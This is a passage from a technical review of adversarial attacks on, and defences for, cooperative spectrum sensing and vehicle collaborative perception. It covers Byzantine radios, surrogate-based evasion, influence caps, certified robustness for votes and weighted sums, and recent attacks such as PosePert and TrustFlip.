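A surrogate can be much more accurate if the attacker can read all of the target's inputs. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, studied mobile networks in which outside companies can install apps that help control the radio equipment. A malicious app may be able to read and alter the data that other apps use. The researchers attacked an app that detects jamming from a spectrogram, an image of signal strength over time and frequency.

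They trained five surrogates on the app's inputs and decisions. One had the same structure as the target, three were standard image-recognition networks, and one had a single layer. With each surrogate, they calculated both a tailored change for every input and one universal change to add to all inputs. The table compares tailored and universal changes of similar average size.

| Surrogate | Agreement with the target before the attack (%) | Target's accuracy after tailored changes (%) | Target's accuracy after a universal change (%) |
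|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure as target | 98.9 | 5.8 | 35.8 |
| DenseNet | 99.6 | 66.2 | 37.3 |
| ResNet | 98.8 | 50.3 | 76.4 |
| MobileNet | 82.8 | 63.6 | 59.8 |
| Single layer | 62.3 | 81.0 | 72.0 |

A model's agreement with the target's past decisions only partly predicted the strength of its attack. The single-layer model had the lowest agreement and produced the weakest tailored changes. But DenseNet, which matched the target's decisions almost perfectly, did slightly less damage with tailored changes than MobileNet, which agreed with the target only 83 per cent of the time. ResNet agreed nearly as often as DenseNet but produced the weakest universal changes. LEB's evaluation step relies on this kind of agreement. The step raised the success ratio on the campus, but a high agreement score does not guarantee that the attacker's false reports will transfer.

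The attacker also has limited time, because the controller that runs these apps has to respond within a second. Calculating one tailored change with DenseNet took four seconds, so the attack missed 87.5 per cent of the spectrograms. The attacker can instead calculate a universal change in advance and apply it immediately. A fusion centre that decides every 30 seconds gives the attacker more time.

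#### When transfer fails

*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) gives further evidence that attacks on radio classifiers can transfer. Changes calculated on two surrogate transformers of different sizes transferred well to another transformer.

Predicting which surrogate will work best is harder. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested nine attacks on defended image classifiers and found no consistent relationship between how hard a surrogate is to fool and how well the attacks it produces transfer.

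Transfer can also fail completely. *CITADEL* (2026) presents a two-stage system for detecting jamming in industrial networks and tests it with four kinds of surrogate, all built differently from the system's own models. Every attack on the second stage alone failed in all 112 configurations. That stage combines several signals to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and its designers conclude that surrogates cannot reproduce it.

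But the same system was more vulnerable to attackers who used no surrogate. They sent altered inputs to the system, observed its responses and adjusted the inputs, using 1,000 to 5,000 queries for each input. One such attack evaded detection more often than attacks that used full knowledge of the system's models. Resistance to surrogate-based attacks is therefore weak evidence of general robustness. *A Black-Box Query Adversarial Attack Method for Signal Detection Networks* also reports a query attack, which reduced a signal detector's average precision by 43.6 per cent and the share of signals it found by 41.2 per cent.

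Query attacks work less well against a fusion centre. It makes one decision per slot, so with 30-second slots, 1,000 queries would take more than eight hours. The channel and the honest reports would change many times in that time, so the attacker could not repeat the same input with one small adjustment. The attacker can avoid this problem by training a surrogate on the centre's ordinary decisions and testing possible false reports on its own computer.

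## How can a fusion centre limit false reports, and what can be proved about it?

The LEB attack succeeds because a few compromised radios can change a learned rule's decision even when all the others report honestly. A fusion centre can limit the influence of any group of radios on its decision. Engineers have tested several defences of this kind, and for simple fusion rules a short calculation gives a certificate of robustness.

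### Votes and the one-half limit

The Chair–Varshney rule is the best way to weight one-bit votes when the centre knows each radio's error rates and uses only the current reports. Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015) note in *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* that the rule becomes a simple majority vote when all the radios are equally reliable and mistake "busy" for "free" as often as the reverse.

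When radios differ in accuracy, the fusion centre gives each report a weight of ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the radio's probability of error. The weight is 2.20 for an error rate of 10 per cent and 0.85 for 30 per cent, so one radio with the lower error rate outvotes two with the higher. This weighting improves accuracy when all reports are honest, but an attacker who takes over a more accurate radio also gains its larger weight.

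With enough compromised radios, the reports become worthless. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, calculate how many this takes when each compromised radio acts independently and knows only its own measurement. A share α of the radios is compromised. Such a radio changes "free" to "busy" with probability P₁₀ and "busy" to "free" with probability P₀₁. The centre is "blind" if a "busy" report is equally likely whether the channel is busy or free, which happens when

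α(P₁₀ + P₀₁) = 1

Neither probability can exceed 1, so the smallest α that blinds the centre is one half, and at that α the compromised radios must reverse every report. Suppose every radio detects a busy channel 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of them reverse every report, then on average 58 per cent of all radios report "busy" when the channel is busy and 42 per cent do when it is free. If half of them reverse every report, both figures are 50 per cent.

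A blind centre can still use prior probabilities. If the channel is busy 80 per cent of the time, a centre that always declares it busy is right 80 per cent of the time.

Attackers who share their measurements need fewer radios, because they detect the signal more accurately and so know better which report would be false. In their 2015 survey, Zhang and colleagues give the blinding share as H/(H + B), where H is an honest radio's detection rate minus its false alarm rate and B is the same difference for a compromised radio. If honest radios have a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, H is 0.6. If cooperation gives the attackers rates of 95 and 5 per cent, B is 0.9 and the blinding share falls to 40 per cent, or eight radios out of 20.

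Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, studied one-bit reports from moving radios whose signal conditions keep changing. They found that an attacker can carry out the best attack without knowing those conditions or the fusion rule, and that the damage depends mainly on the share of radios that are compromised. In the campus experiment, by contrast, the location of the compromised radios mattered about as much as their number.

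### What a longer record adds

The one-half limit applies to a centre that judges each slot separately and cannot tell which radios are lying. A centre that keeps records may be able to identify the lying radios, but not every kind of record helps. Anand, Rawat and colleagues (2010), in *Collaborative spectrum sensing in the presence of byzantine attacks*, showed that above a certain share of attackers, no reputation-based fusion scheme gains anything. Reputation scores usually compare a radio's reports with the centre's own decisions, which are useless as a reference when the centre is blind.

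*Adaptive Learning of Byzantines' Behavior in Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2011) reports that a centre can identify attackers from their history, however large a share of the radios they make up. According to Abrardo and colleagues, the method compares each radio's behaviour with that expected of an honest one, but needs a very long record to work well. For example, if a channel is busy 80 per cent of the time, an honest radio with the 90 per cent detection and 10 per cent false-alarm rates above reports "busy" in 74 per cent of slots, while one that always lies reports it in 26 per cent.

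Abrardo and colleagues also show that discarding suspicious reports wastes information. If the centre knows that a radio always lies, it can reverse the radio's reports and learn as much from them as from an honest radio's. They derive the best rule for a centre that decides about several slots together and knows how often compromised radios lie. The table gives the rule's error rates in simulations with ten radios and ten slots.

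| What the centre knows | Error if attackers lie half the time (%) | Error if attackers always lie (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each radio is compromised with probability 40 per cent | 1.76 | 26.63 |
| Exactly four radios are compromised | 1.01 | 0.11 |

The large difference in the last column comes from what the centre knows about the number of compromised radios. Honest and lying radios produce mirror-image records, so the centre trusts whichever group is larger. If each radio is compromised with probability 40 per cent, the liars outnumber the honest radios 17 per cent of the time and equal them 20 per cent of the time. The centre is wrong whenever the liars are in the majority and half the time when the groups are equal, or 27 per cent of the time overall. If it knows that exactly four radios are compromised, it can identify the smaller group as the liars.

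Attackers who expect to be identified therefore do better by lying at random half the time, so that their reports carry no information. In practice, the centre would not know how often they lie. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) treats the two sides' choices as a game. With eight of 20 sensors compromised and four slots of records, neither side has a single choice that remains best once the other responds, so both have to randomise.

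*Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* (2006) proves that, in an idealised model, a network can cancel the effect of the attack entirely by transmitting first and verifying afterwards, provided fewer than half of its sensors are compromised. The result concerns how much information the network can carry reliably, and does not guarantee that any one decision is correct.

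### Capping the influence of groups

To defend against their own attack, Luo and colleagues proposed limiting the influence of every small group of radios, which does not require identifying the attackers.

They define a group's decision-flipping influence as the share of alternative reports from that group that would change the centre's decision while the other reports stay the same. If the centre tries 1,000 alternatives and 150 change the decision, the group's influence is 15 per cent. For a group of s radios out of n, the cap on influence is

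δ = 1 / (1 + e^(−c₁(s − n/2))) − c₂ Σ d_j

The first term rises with the size of the group and equals one half when the group contains half the radios. The second term lowers the cap for groups whose measurements have changed since training. For each radio j, d_j is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of its old and new readings. If 30 per cent of a radio's readings used to fall below some level and 50 per cent do now, d_j is at least 0.2. The radio may be sending false reports, or its surroundings may simply have changed, but in both cases the old training data are a poor guide to its reports.

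The settings c₁ and c₂ control how strict the cap is. With c₁ = 0.05 and c₂ = 0.5, the cap for a group of four radios out of 20 is 43 per cent if nothing has changed, and 3 per cent if d_j is 0.2 for each of the four. When a group's influence reaches its cap, the centre reduces the group's weight to the cap and passes the new weight to whatever defence it already uses.

Twenty radios form more than a million possible groups, too many to check in every slot. Luo and colleagues found that checking groups of more than four brought almost no further benefit, which leaves 6,195 groups to check.

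*Low-cost Influence-Limiting Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation further. Its method divides the radios at random into two halves and measures the influence of each. If only one half exceeds its cap, the method divides that half again and repeats the test. If both do, it reduces the weights of both, and if neither does, it stops. This took less than 20 per cent of the original method's time. However, the random split can separate compromised radios, and the search ignores a half that contains too few of them to exceed its cap.

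The table shows the disruption ratio. The row without compromised radios shows ordinary errors.

| Compromised radios (of 20) | Trust-based defence only (%) | With influence limits (%) | With the cheaper search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 21 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 34 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 45 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

With eight compromised radios, the limits reduce disruption from 45 to 9.5 per cent. Without an attack, they raise errors from two to eight in every 1,000 slots. If the only aim is to make fewer wrong decisions, the limits are worthwhile if such an attack is under way more than about 2 per cent of the time.

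The defence is less impressive when used alone. On a support vector machine with no other protection, it reduced disruption from 85 to 27 per cent. In the same test, four older defences designed for spectrum sensing reduced it to between 31 and 38 per cent, so the best of them was four percentage points worse.

The results may also be hard to reproduce, because the original paper gives c₁ = 0.05 and c₂ = 0.5 in one experiment and swaps the two values in the next. Before any deduction for changed readings, the cap for a single radio is 39 per cent with c₁ = 0.05 and about 1 per cent with c₁ = 0.5. The 2021 paper uses c₁ = 0.05 and c₂ = 0.5.

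### Detecting reports close to the boundary

An attacker who makes the smallest change that flips a decision leaves the reports just past the decision boundary, whereas honest reports usually lie further away. Zhao and colleagues use this difference to detect attacks. For each slot, the centre calculates the distance from the reports to the boundary. It then compares a batch of these distances with those from training, and raises an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

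Finding the shortest distance to a neural network's decision boundary normally takes many steps. Zhao and colleagues simplify the search with a standard model of received power, under which the best possible rule is a weighted sum of the readings. The boundary of such a rule is flat, so the shortest path to it runs in a known direction. The centre moves the reports in that direction until the network's decision changes, then narrows down the crossing point by repeated halving. Each step takes less than half as long as a step in any of the three general-purpose methods they compared.

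When seven of 20 radios were compromised and there was an attack in every slot, the detector caught the attack in 97 per cent of 25-slot batches, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 1 per cent. Attackers can avoid detection by attacking less often, as the table shows.

| Share of slots attacked (%) | Detected in batches of 25 (%) | Detected in batches of 100 (%) | Detected in batches of 200 (%) |
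|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 4.7 | 48.5 | 96.0 |
| 50 | 27.2 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| 100 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Larger batches let the fusion centre detect less frequent attacks but take longer to collect. At 30 seconds per slot, a batch of 25 slots takes 12.5 minutes and a batch of 200 takes 100 minutes.

Zhao and colleagues say that infrequent attacks do little harm. This is reasonable if 10 per cent of slots are attacked, but not if half are. Their method of creating false reports succeeded 42 per cent of the time, so attacking half the slots would make about 21 per cent of decisions wrong. The centre would miss such an attack in nearly three out of four batches of 25.

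### Why these defences give no certificate

Influence is an average over possible reports, but an attacker looks for the worst case. If a group's influence is 5 per cent, one in 20 of its alternative reports flips the decision, and the attacker needs only one. Lowering a radio's weight does not solve the problem by itself, because the radio can still change the total by reporting an extreme value. The reductions in disruption were measured on one set of recordings against particular attacks.

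The distance detector raises an alarm after a batch of slots, but it doesn't identify the false reports or prevent wrong decisions. Zhao and colleagues argue that attackers cannot evade it, because placing the reports at a chosen distance from the boundary requires knowing the honest radios' readings and the rule's weights. Their argument doesn't rule out an attacker who makes the distances look ordinary as a group, which doesn't require an exact distance in every slot.

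A certificate against r compromised radios requires every group of r radios to have exactly zero influence, whatever reports the group sends. For votes and weighted sums, checking this takes only arithmetic. The certificates below are calculated from invented numbers, not published experimental results.

### Certificates for votes

If 14 of 20 radios vote "busy" and the other six vote "free", four false reports can at most produce a tie. The certified radius is therefore four if ties go to "busy" and three if they go to "free".

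"Busy" and "free" decisions need not be equally well protected. Under Kailkhura and colleagues' assumptions, the best rule declares the channel busy when at least K of the N radios report it busy, and K need not be a majority. With K = 5, a "busy" decision with 14 "busy" votes is safe against nine false reports, but a "free" decision with two "busy" votes is safe against only two, because three more would overturn it. An operator who mainly wants to avoid interfering with the broadcaster might accept the weaker protection for "free" decisions.

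The radios' accuracy affects how often a vote has a useful certificate. The table is for 20 radios that make errors independently and a vote that needs at least 11 correct reports to be right. To remain right after r false reports, the vote must start with at least 11 + r correct reports.

| Accuracy of each radio (%) | Right without an attack (%) | Right despite any 4 false reports (%) | Right despite any 8 false reports (%) |
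|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 95.2 | 41.6 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 99.7 | 80.4 | 6.9 |
| 90 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 39.2 |
| 95 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.6 |

Eight of 20 is below the one-half limit for independent attackers, but even if each radio is right 90 per cent of the time, the vote can be certified against eight compromised radios in only 39 per cent of slots. This is partly because certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could choose new radios in every slot. If the same eight are always compromised and always vote for the wrong answer, the vote is right whenever at least 11 of the 12 honest radios are right, which happens 66 per cent of the time. Real radios share obstacles and interference, so their errors are not independent and the true figures could differ considerably.

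### Certificates for weighted sums

In Zhao and colleagues' model, the best rule for combining reports of signal strength is a weighted sum. A radio's weight is proportional to 1/b₀ − 1/b₁, where b₀ and b₁ are its average readings when the channel is free and busy. A rooftop radio whose average rises from 1 to 10 when the broadcaster transmits has a weight of 0.9, while an indoor radio whose average rises only from 1 to 1.25 has a weight of 0.2.

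Suppose the centre declares the channel busy when the score Σ w_j x_j is above a threshold, where x_j is the report of radio j and w_j is its positive weight. Every report must lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A compromised radio can then lower the score by at most w_j(x_j − l), or raise it by at most w_j(u − x_j). No r compromised radios can change the decision if the r largest possible changes towards the threshold add up to less than the score's distance from it.

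In the example below, five radios report values between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

| Radio | Report | Unequal weight | Largest drop in score | Equal weight | Largest drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

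With unequal weights, the score is 0.82, which is 0.32 above the threshold. Radio 1 alone can lower it by 0.36, so the rule tolerates no compromised radios. With equal weights, the score is slightly lower, at 0.78, which is 0.28 above the threshold, but no single radio can lower it by more than 0.18. Two radios can lower it by 0.34, so the certified radius is one.

Equal weights ignore real differences in radio quality, so they are not always better. The calculation lets an operator compare the accuracy gained from unequal weights with the robustness lost.

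It also shows which radios matter most. In the earlier example of eight rooftop and twelve indoor radios, the total was 812 for a busy channel and the boundary was at 406. If no reading can be below 0, each rooftop radio can lower the total by 100 and each indoor radio by only 1. The decision is safe against any four radios but not against five on the roof. It is also safe against all twelve indoor radios plus three rooftop ones, which is 15 of the 20. A corruption budget can therefore be much larger if it specifies where the compromised radios are, not just how many there are.

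Without limits on the reports, any radio with a weight above zero can force either decision, just as one participant can control a mean in federated learning. Tighter limits give larger certificates. If the reports in the equal-weight example had to be at least 0.3, the rule would tolerate two compromised radios instead of one, but the centre would have to reject or adjust honest readings below 0.3. As with an outlier filter, the centre must also set the limits in advance or with trusted data.

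The same idea extends to some non-linear rules. Suppose the centre uses a neural network built so that a higher reading can never change its decision from "busy" to "free". A compromised group then does the most damage to a "busy" decision by reporting the lowest permitted values. With 20 radios, the centre can test every group of four in 4,845 runs of the network, and every group of eight in 125,970. Luo et al. and Zhao et al. both rely on higher readings indicating "busy", but a network trained in the ordinary way may break this pattern for some inputs, and the certificate would then be invalid.

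### Giving each model its own sensors

A centre could also try partition voting, in which each poisoned training example can affect only one model. Suppose it trains one model on each of five hours of recordings and lets the five models vote. Poisoned examples from a single hour can then change only one vote. But every model takes reports from all 20 radios, so one false report at decision time reaches all five models and might change every vote. A radio that was compromised during all five hours could also have poisoned every model's training data.

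The centre should instead divide the radios among the five models, so that each model trains and votes using only the readings from its own four radios. A compromised radio can then change at most one vote. If all five models agree, two compromised radios can reduce the vote to 3–2 but cannot overturn it, so the certified radius is two. The radius is one for a 4–1 vote and zero for a 3–2 vote.

This certificate covers poisoned examples and false reports together, because it assumes that a compromised radio can control its model completely. It holds only if nothing else connects the groups. If the centre labels its training data with its own past decisions, for example, a compromised radio may have influenced the labels for all five models. Shared trust scores would create the same problem.

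Grouping also helps when an attacker is likely to compromise certain radios together, such as those that have the same owner or run the same software. If these radios are all in one group, they can change only one vote. The result of a unanimous vote therefore stays the same even if an attacker compromises two whole groups, or eight radios.

Whether grouping beats a simple majority vote of all 20 radios depends on how much accuracy a model gains from combining four radios' readings. If each of the five models is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right 77 per cent of the time, and those decisions are certified against two compromised radios. A majority vote among 20 independent radios that are each right 70 per cent of the time certifies the same share of correct decisions. If single radios are more accurate than that and the group models stay at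 95 per cent, the simple vote certifies more decisions against any two compromised radios.

### A published guarantee on error over time

*Binary Hypothesis Testing With Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Yan and Mo, 2018) proves a different kind of guarantee for fusion. Up to n of the m sensors may be compromised, and these can coordinate and send any values. The attacker knows the fusion rule and the true state, while the centre knows n but not which sensors are compromised. The centre makes a new decision after each set of reports, using all those received so far.

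The guarantee concerns how quickly the worst-case probability of error, ε(k), shrinks as the number of time steps k grows. Ren and colleagues measure this by the long-run value of −ln ε(k)/k. If the value is 0.1, the probability of error shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−0.1k), so 100 more steps divide it by about 22,000. They call this rate "security" under the worst possible attacker and "efficiency" with no attacker.

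A rule designed to perform well when some sensors are compromised may do badly when none are, and vice versa. Ren and colleagues prove the best combinations of performance in the two cases and give rules that achieve them. In general, preparing for more compromised sensors is likely to reduce performance when none are compromised. In some cases, though, one rule is best at both, for instance when the readings are normally distributed with the same variance in both states and differ only in their mean.

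The proof assumes that readings are independent, that all honest sensors have the same distribution of readings and that the state does not change. For a television channel measured every 30 seconds, 100 steps take 50 minutes, during which the broadcaster may switch on or off. The rate also applies only in the long run, so it does not limit the error after any particular number of steps. A count of votes can show which individual decisions are safe, but this guarantee cannot, because it covers only the probability of error.

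## Do guarantees hold when vehicles share what they perceive?

In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles, and sometimes roadside sensors, send each other what they have perceived. Each vehicle fuses what it receives with its own data to build a picture of the road. For example, an oncoming vehicle might see a pedestrian who is hidden from a driverless car by a parked lorry. The vehicles exchange far more data than radios that each send one signal strength to a fusion centre, which combines them into a single yes-or-no decision.

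Vehicles can share their data at different stages of processing:

- In early fusion, they send raw sensor data, usually from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. This keeps the most detail but needs the most bandwidth.
- In intermediate fusion, they send feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network calculates from the raw data partway through its work.
- In late fusion, they send finished results, such as a box around each detected car. This needs the least bandwidth but loses detail.

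*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes intermediate fusion as the dominant approach, and most research on attacks and defences concerns it. A false feature map shared this way is a false report rather than a poisoned training example, so a certificate against poisoned examples does not cover it.

In *Among Us*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) measured how much a malicious partner could harm detection, using six vehicles at a simulated junction. They scored detection by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. A vehicle using only its own sensors scored 63.5, and fusing data from five honest partners raised this to 81.3. When one of the five was malicious and the vehicle had no defence, the score fell to 39.7, lower than the vehicle scored alone.

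### Why feature maps are hard to bound

The certificate for a weighted sum of radio reports depends on each report's range, its weight and the direction in which it pushes the decision. These are not available in a usable form for a feature map. In one common test system, each vehicle sends a feature map with 256 numbers at each position of a 32 by 32 grid, or 262,144 numbers in all. The numbers have no physical unit or natural limits. A neural network then processes them further, so raising one of them might make a detection more likely in one scene and less likely in another.

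Limiting the total change does not help much either. Zhang, Zhang and Mao attacked a system whose map had about 140,000 positions, and changing about 50 of them was enough to shift where the receiving vehicle perceived a car.

Honest vehicles also disagree more than honest radios do, because the radios all listen for the same broadcaster, while vehicles share data because they see different things. Lin, Huang and colleagues call the resulting problem verification asymmetry, meaning that a partner's data are most valuable where the receiving vehicle has the least evidence to check them against (*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, 2026).

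### ROBOSAC: drawing partners at random

Li and colleagues' defence, ROBOSAC, looks for a group of partners that contains no attacker. The vehicle first detects objects using only its own data. It then draws s partners at random, fuses their data with its own and compares the two sets of bounding boxes. If they are similar enough, it accepts the fused result. Otherwise it draws again, up to N times, and if every draw fails it uses its own result.

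The number of draws follows from a short calculation. If a share η of the partners is malicious, a randomly chosen partner is honest with probability 1 − η, and all s are honest with probability (1 − η)^s. The chance that every one of N draws includes an attacker is [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N. To find a clean group with probability p, the vehicle therefore needs

N = ⌈ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − η)^s)⌉

Suppose 20 per cent of partners are malicious and the vehicle wants to collaborate with five partners. A random draw of five contains no malicious partners with probability 0.8⁵, or 32.8 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of at least one such draw, the number of draws N must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(0.672) = 11.6, which rounds up to 12.

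The formula treats each partner in a group as an independent draw, which is a poor approximation when a vehicle has few partners. If a vehicle has five partners and one is malicious, for example, it can never draw a clean group of five. The experiments also used five partners, and the success rate was between 96 and 100 per cent in most settings but fell to 89 per cent in one and 86 per cent in another. Counting the possible groups explains both exceptions. With one attacker and groups of four, only one of the five possible groups is clean, so the nine draws that the formula prescribes succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87 per cent. With two attackers and groups of three, one group in ten is clean, and 19 draws succeed 86 per cent of the time.

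Time also limits the number of draws. Each fused detection took 27 milliseconds, so Li and colleagues estimate that a vehicle that gets new data five times a second has time for seven draws. With one attacker, groups of three and up to seven draws, average precision was 77.3, close to the 78.0 achieved with three honest partners.

Even an exact formula would guarantee only that the vehicle probably draws a group without attackers at some point. Whether the group it accepts has no attackers depends on the comparison, which works only if an attack visibly changes the detected objects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler attack could pass. The vehicle must also be able to trust its own sensors, and it must either know the share of attackers or estimate that share by trying all its partners first and then smaller groups.

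### MADE: a limit on false alarms

*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) runs two tests on each partner separately. One test measures how much the detected boxes change when the vehicle adds that partner's data. The other measures how unusual the change in the feature map is, using a neural network trained on the changes that honest partners cause.

The vehicle compares each of a partner's two scores with stored scores from honest pairs of vehicles. If 27 of 2,800 stored scores are at least as high as the partner's, the p-value is (27 + 1)/(2,800 + 1), or about 1 per cent. The vehicle excludes a partner if either p-value is at most 2.5 per cent or both are at most 5 per cent. This rule, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, is meant to keep the share of honest partners excluded at about 5 per cent.

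The limit holds only if honest partners on the road resemble those in the stored data. In the simulated tests, the false-alarm rate was between 5.5 and 7.6 per cent. The stored data came from scenes with two or three vehicles and the test scenes had four, which may explain why the rate exceeded the limit. On recordings from real roads, false alarms lowered average precision from 65.0 to 60.6 when there was no attack.

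There is no corresponding limit on missed attackers. MADE caught 59 per cent of malicious partners that made the smallest changes tested and about 95 per cent of those that made larger ones. Colluding attackers are harder to catch because each can change too little to stand out. With three colluding attackers and no honest partners, average precision was 44.0, compared with 49.6 for a vehicle set to ignore all three.

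### The CP-Guard family: splitting partners into groups

CP-Guard (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) works even when the share of attackers is unknown. The vehicle splits its partners into two groups and compares each group's fused result with its own. It accepts a group whose result agrees and splits one whose result does not, until it has isolated the attackers or found enough honest partners.

With 100 partners and one attacker, seven rounds of splitting and at most 14 comparisons are enough to find the attacker. With five partners, CP-Guard needed 4.8 to 8 comparisons on average, depending on the number of attackers, so it saved little or nothing over checking each partner separately. Its worst case was 8 comparisons, compared with 46 for ROBOSAC.

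The task in these tests was to label every part of a map seen from above as road, pavement, vehicle and so on. The score measures how well the labelled areas overlap the true ones. It was 40.5 with honest partners, 37.1 for a vehicle without partners and 14.3 under the strongest attack. CP-Guard restored it to 39.3, but this result depends on the threshold for how much disagreement the vehicle tolerates. With a poorly chosen threshold, the score under the same attack was 26.0, well below the score without partners.

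Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-uniGuard*, extend CP-Guard to object detection and adjust the threshold while the vehicle drives. They criticise the related CP-Guard+ because it trains a detector on examples of malicious feature maps and may miss attacks unlike those examples. The evidence for CP-Guard is experimental, and the method provides no certificate.

### A Bayesian method that trusts no vehicle

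All these defences use the vehicle's own perception as a reference. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers can corrupt that perception too, for instance by firing laser pulses at the vehicle's lidar. Their method, Pseudo-Random Bayesian Inference (PRBI), instead compares each result with the last one it accepted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between consecutive results averaged about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 during one.

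PRBI divides all the vehicles, including the receiving one, into two groups and checks each group's fused result. If the division is random, a group contains none of the k attackers with probability about 2^(−k). The number of attackers is therefore roughly log₂(1/η), where η now stands for the share of checks that vehicles have passed. If a quarter have passed, the estimate is two attackers.

The method also uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each vehicle is honest, and puts the most suspicious vehicles in the same group. If its estimate of the number of attackers is too low, an attacker remains in the other group, the check fails, and the method raises the estimate. Yu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true number.

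In tests with five vehicles, PRBI identified every attacker within about two to four frames on average, using 2.5 checks per frame. In one setting, it wrongly flagged honest vehicles 6 per cent of the time. With two attackers, it recovered between 79 and 87 per cent of the average precision lost to the attack. Larger groups take much longer. With 15 vehicles, PRBI needs about 100 frames, or 20 seconds at five frames per second, and with 20 vehicles it needs up to 500 frames, or 100 seconds.

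The proof assumes that the first frame is clean, that the same vehicles are malicious throughout, and that any group containing an attacker fails its check. An attacker who sometimes sends honest data violates the last assumption. A gradual attack might also succeed, because each accepted result becomes the reference for the next.

The table compares what the methods guarantee with what they leave open.

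| Method | Guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | A stated chance of drawing at least one group without attackers | Whether the accepted group is clean |
| MADE | A limit of about 5% on honest partners wrongly excluded | How many attackers it misses |
| CP-Guard | None; experimental results only | Any attack not tested |
| PRBI | The estimated number of attackers converges to the true number | Errors before convergence, and attacks that pass a check |

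The first is a probability over random draws, the second is a statistical error rate, and the result for PRBI is about long-run behavior, so none of them certifies an individual detection.

### Attacks published in 2026

Recent attacks exploit these gaps. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and recorded driving data, as is typical of the field. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* and found that testing still relies mostly on simulation, curated benchmarks and offline evaluation.

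#### False data where nobody can check

Lin and colleagues build on an earlier attack called Pretend Benign, in which a malicious partner agrees with the receiving vehicle about everything the vehicle can see and falsifies only what the vehicle cannot see. Pretend Benign required full knowledge of the victim's model and transferred poorly to other models. The new version uses several surrogate models instead.

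The attacker controls one partner and sees the feature maps, positions and times that the vehicles exchange. It does not know the victim's model or receive feedback from it, but its feature maps must be in a format that the victim can use. The LEB attack on radio sensing also used surrogates, but it had to learn from the fusion centre's announced decisions.

The attack evaded ROBOSAC and another consistency check nearly 100 per cent of the time. The attacker did most of the work in advance, so producing each false message took less than 56 milliseconds, fast enough to use while driving.

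In reply, Lin and colleagues propose STTrust, which also checks whether objects move plausibly over time and keeps a trust score for each sender. An invented car may appear suddenly or jump between frames even if it looks normal in each one. STTrust detected more than 90 per cent of these attacks.

#### Small shifts that add up

PosePert, an attack by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, shifts the apparent position of a real car by up to half a metre in each frame, instead of inventing or hiding cars. The attacker controls one vehicle and knows the shared perception model, but not how the victim tracks objects or plans its route. The false bounding box still overlaps the true one, so a consistency check treats the difference as ordinary error. Over several frames, however, the shifts can make a car in the next lane seem to be moving into the victim's path.

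In driving simulations, this caused unnecessary braking in 75 per cent of scenarios. Shifting an approaching car away from the victim's path increased the risk of collision in 40 per cent of scenarios. Existing defences, including ROBOSAC and MADE, detected fewer than 13 per cent of the attacks. PoseGuard, the researchers' defence, checks for anomalies around the objects that matter most for safety instead of averaging over the whole map. It detected between 58 and 84 per cent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

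#### Turning trust scores against honest vehicles

*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called TrustFlip that requires no malicious vehicle or false message. The attacker places a specially shaped object by the road or mounts it on a car. Lidar detects the object from some directions but not others, so one honest vehicle misses it while the others report it. The defence attributes the disagreement to that vehicle and ignores or discounts its data. To design the object, the attacker must know the perception model and the defence in advance.

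The attack caused defences to flag or suppress the targeted vehicle in up to 88 per cent of scenarios. Average precision fell by up to 6 points, or up to 13 when the attacker could choose favourable scenarios. Tests of physical prototypes with real lidar confirmed that the objects look different from different directions.

No vehicle falsifies its data in this attack, so even a proof against any number of vehicles that do would not cover it. A corruption budget would also have to include objects that cause uncompromised sensors to give false readings.

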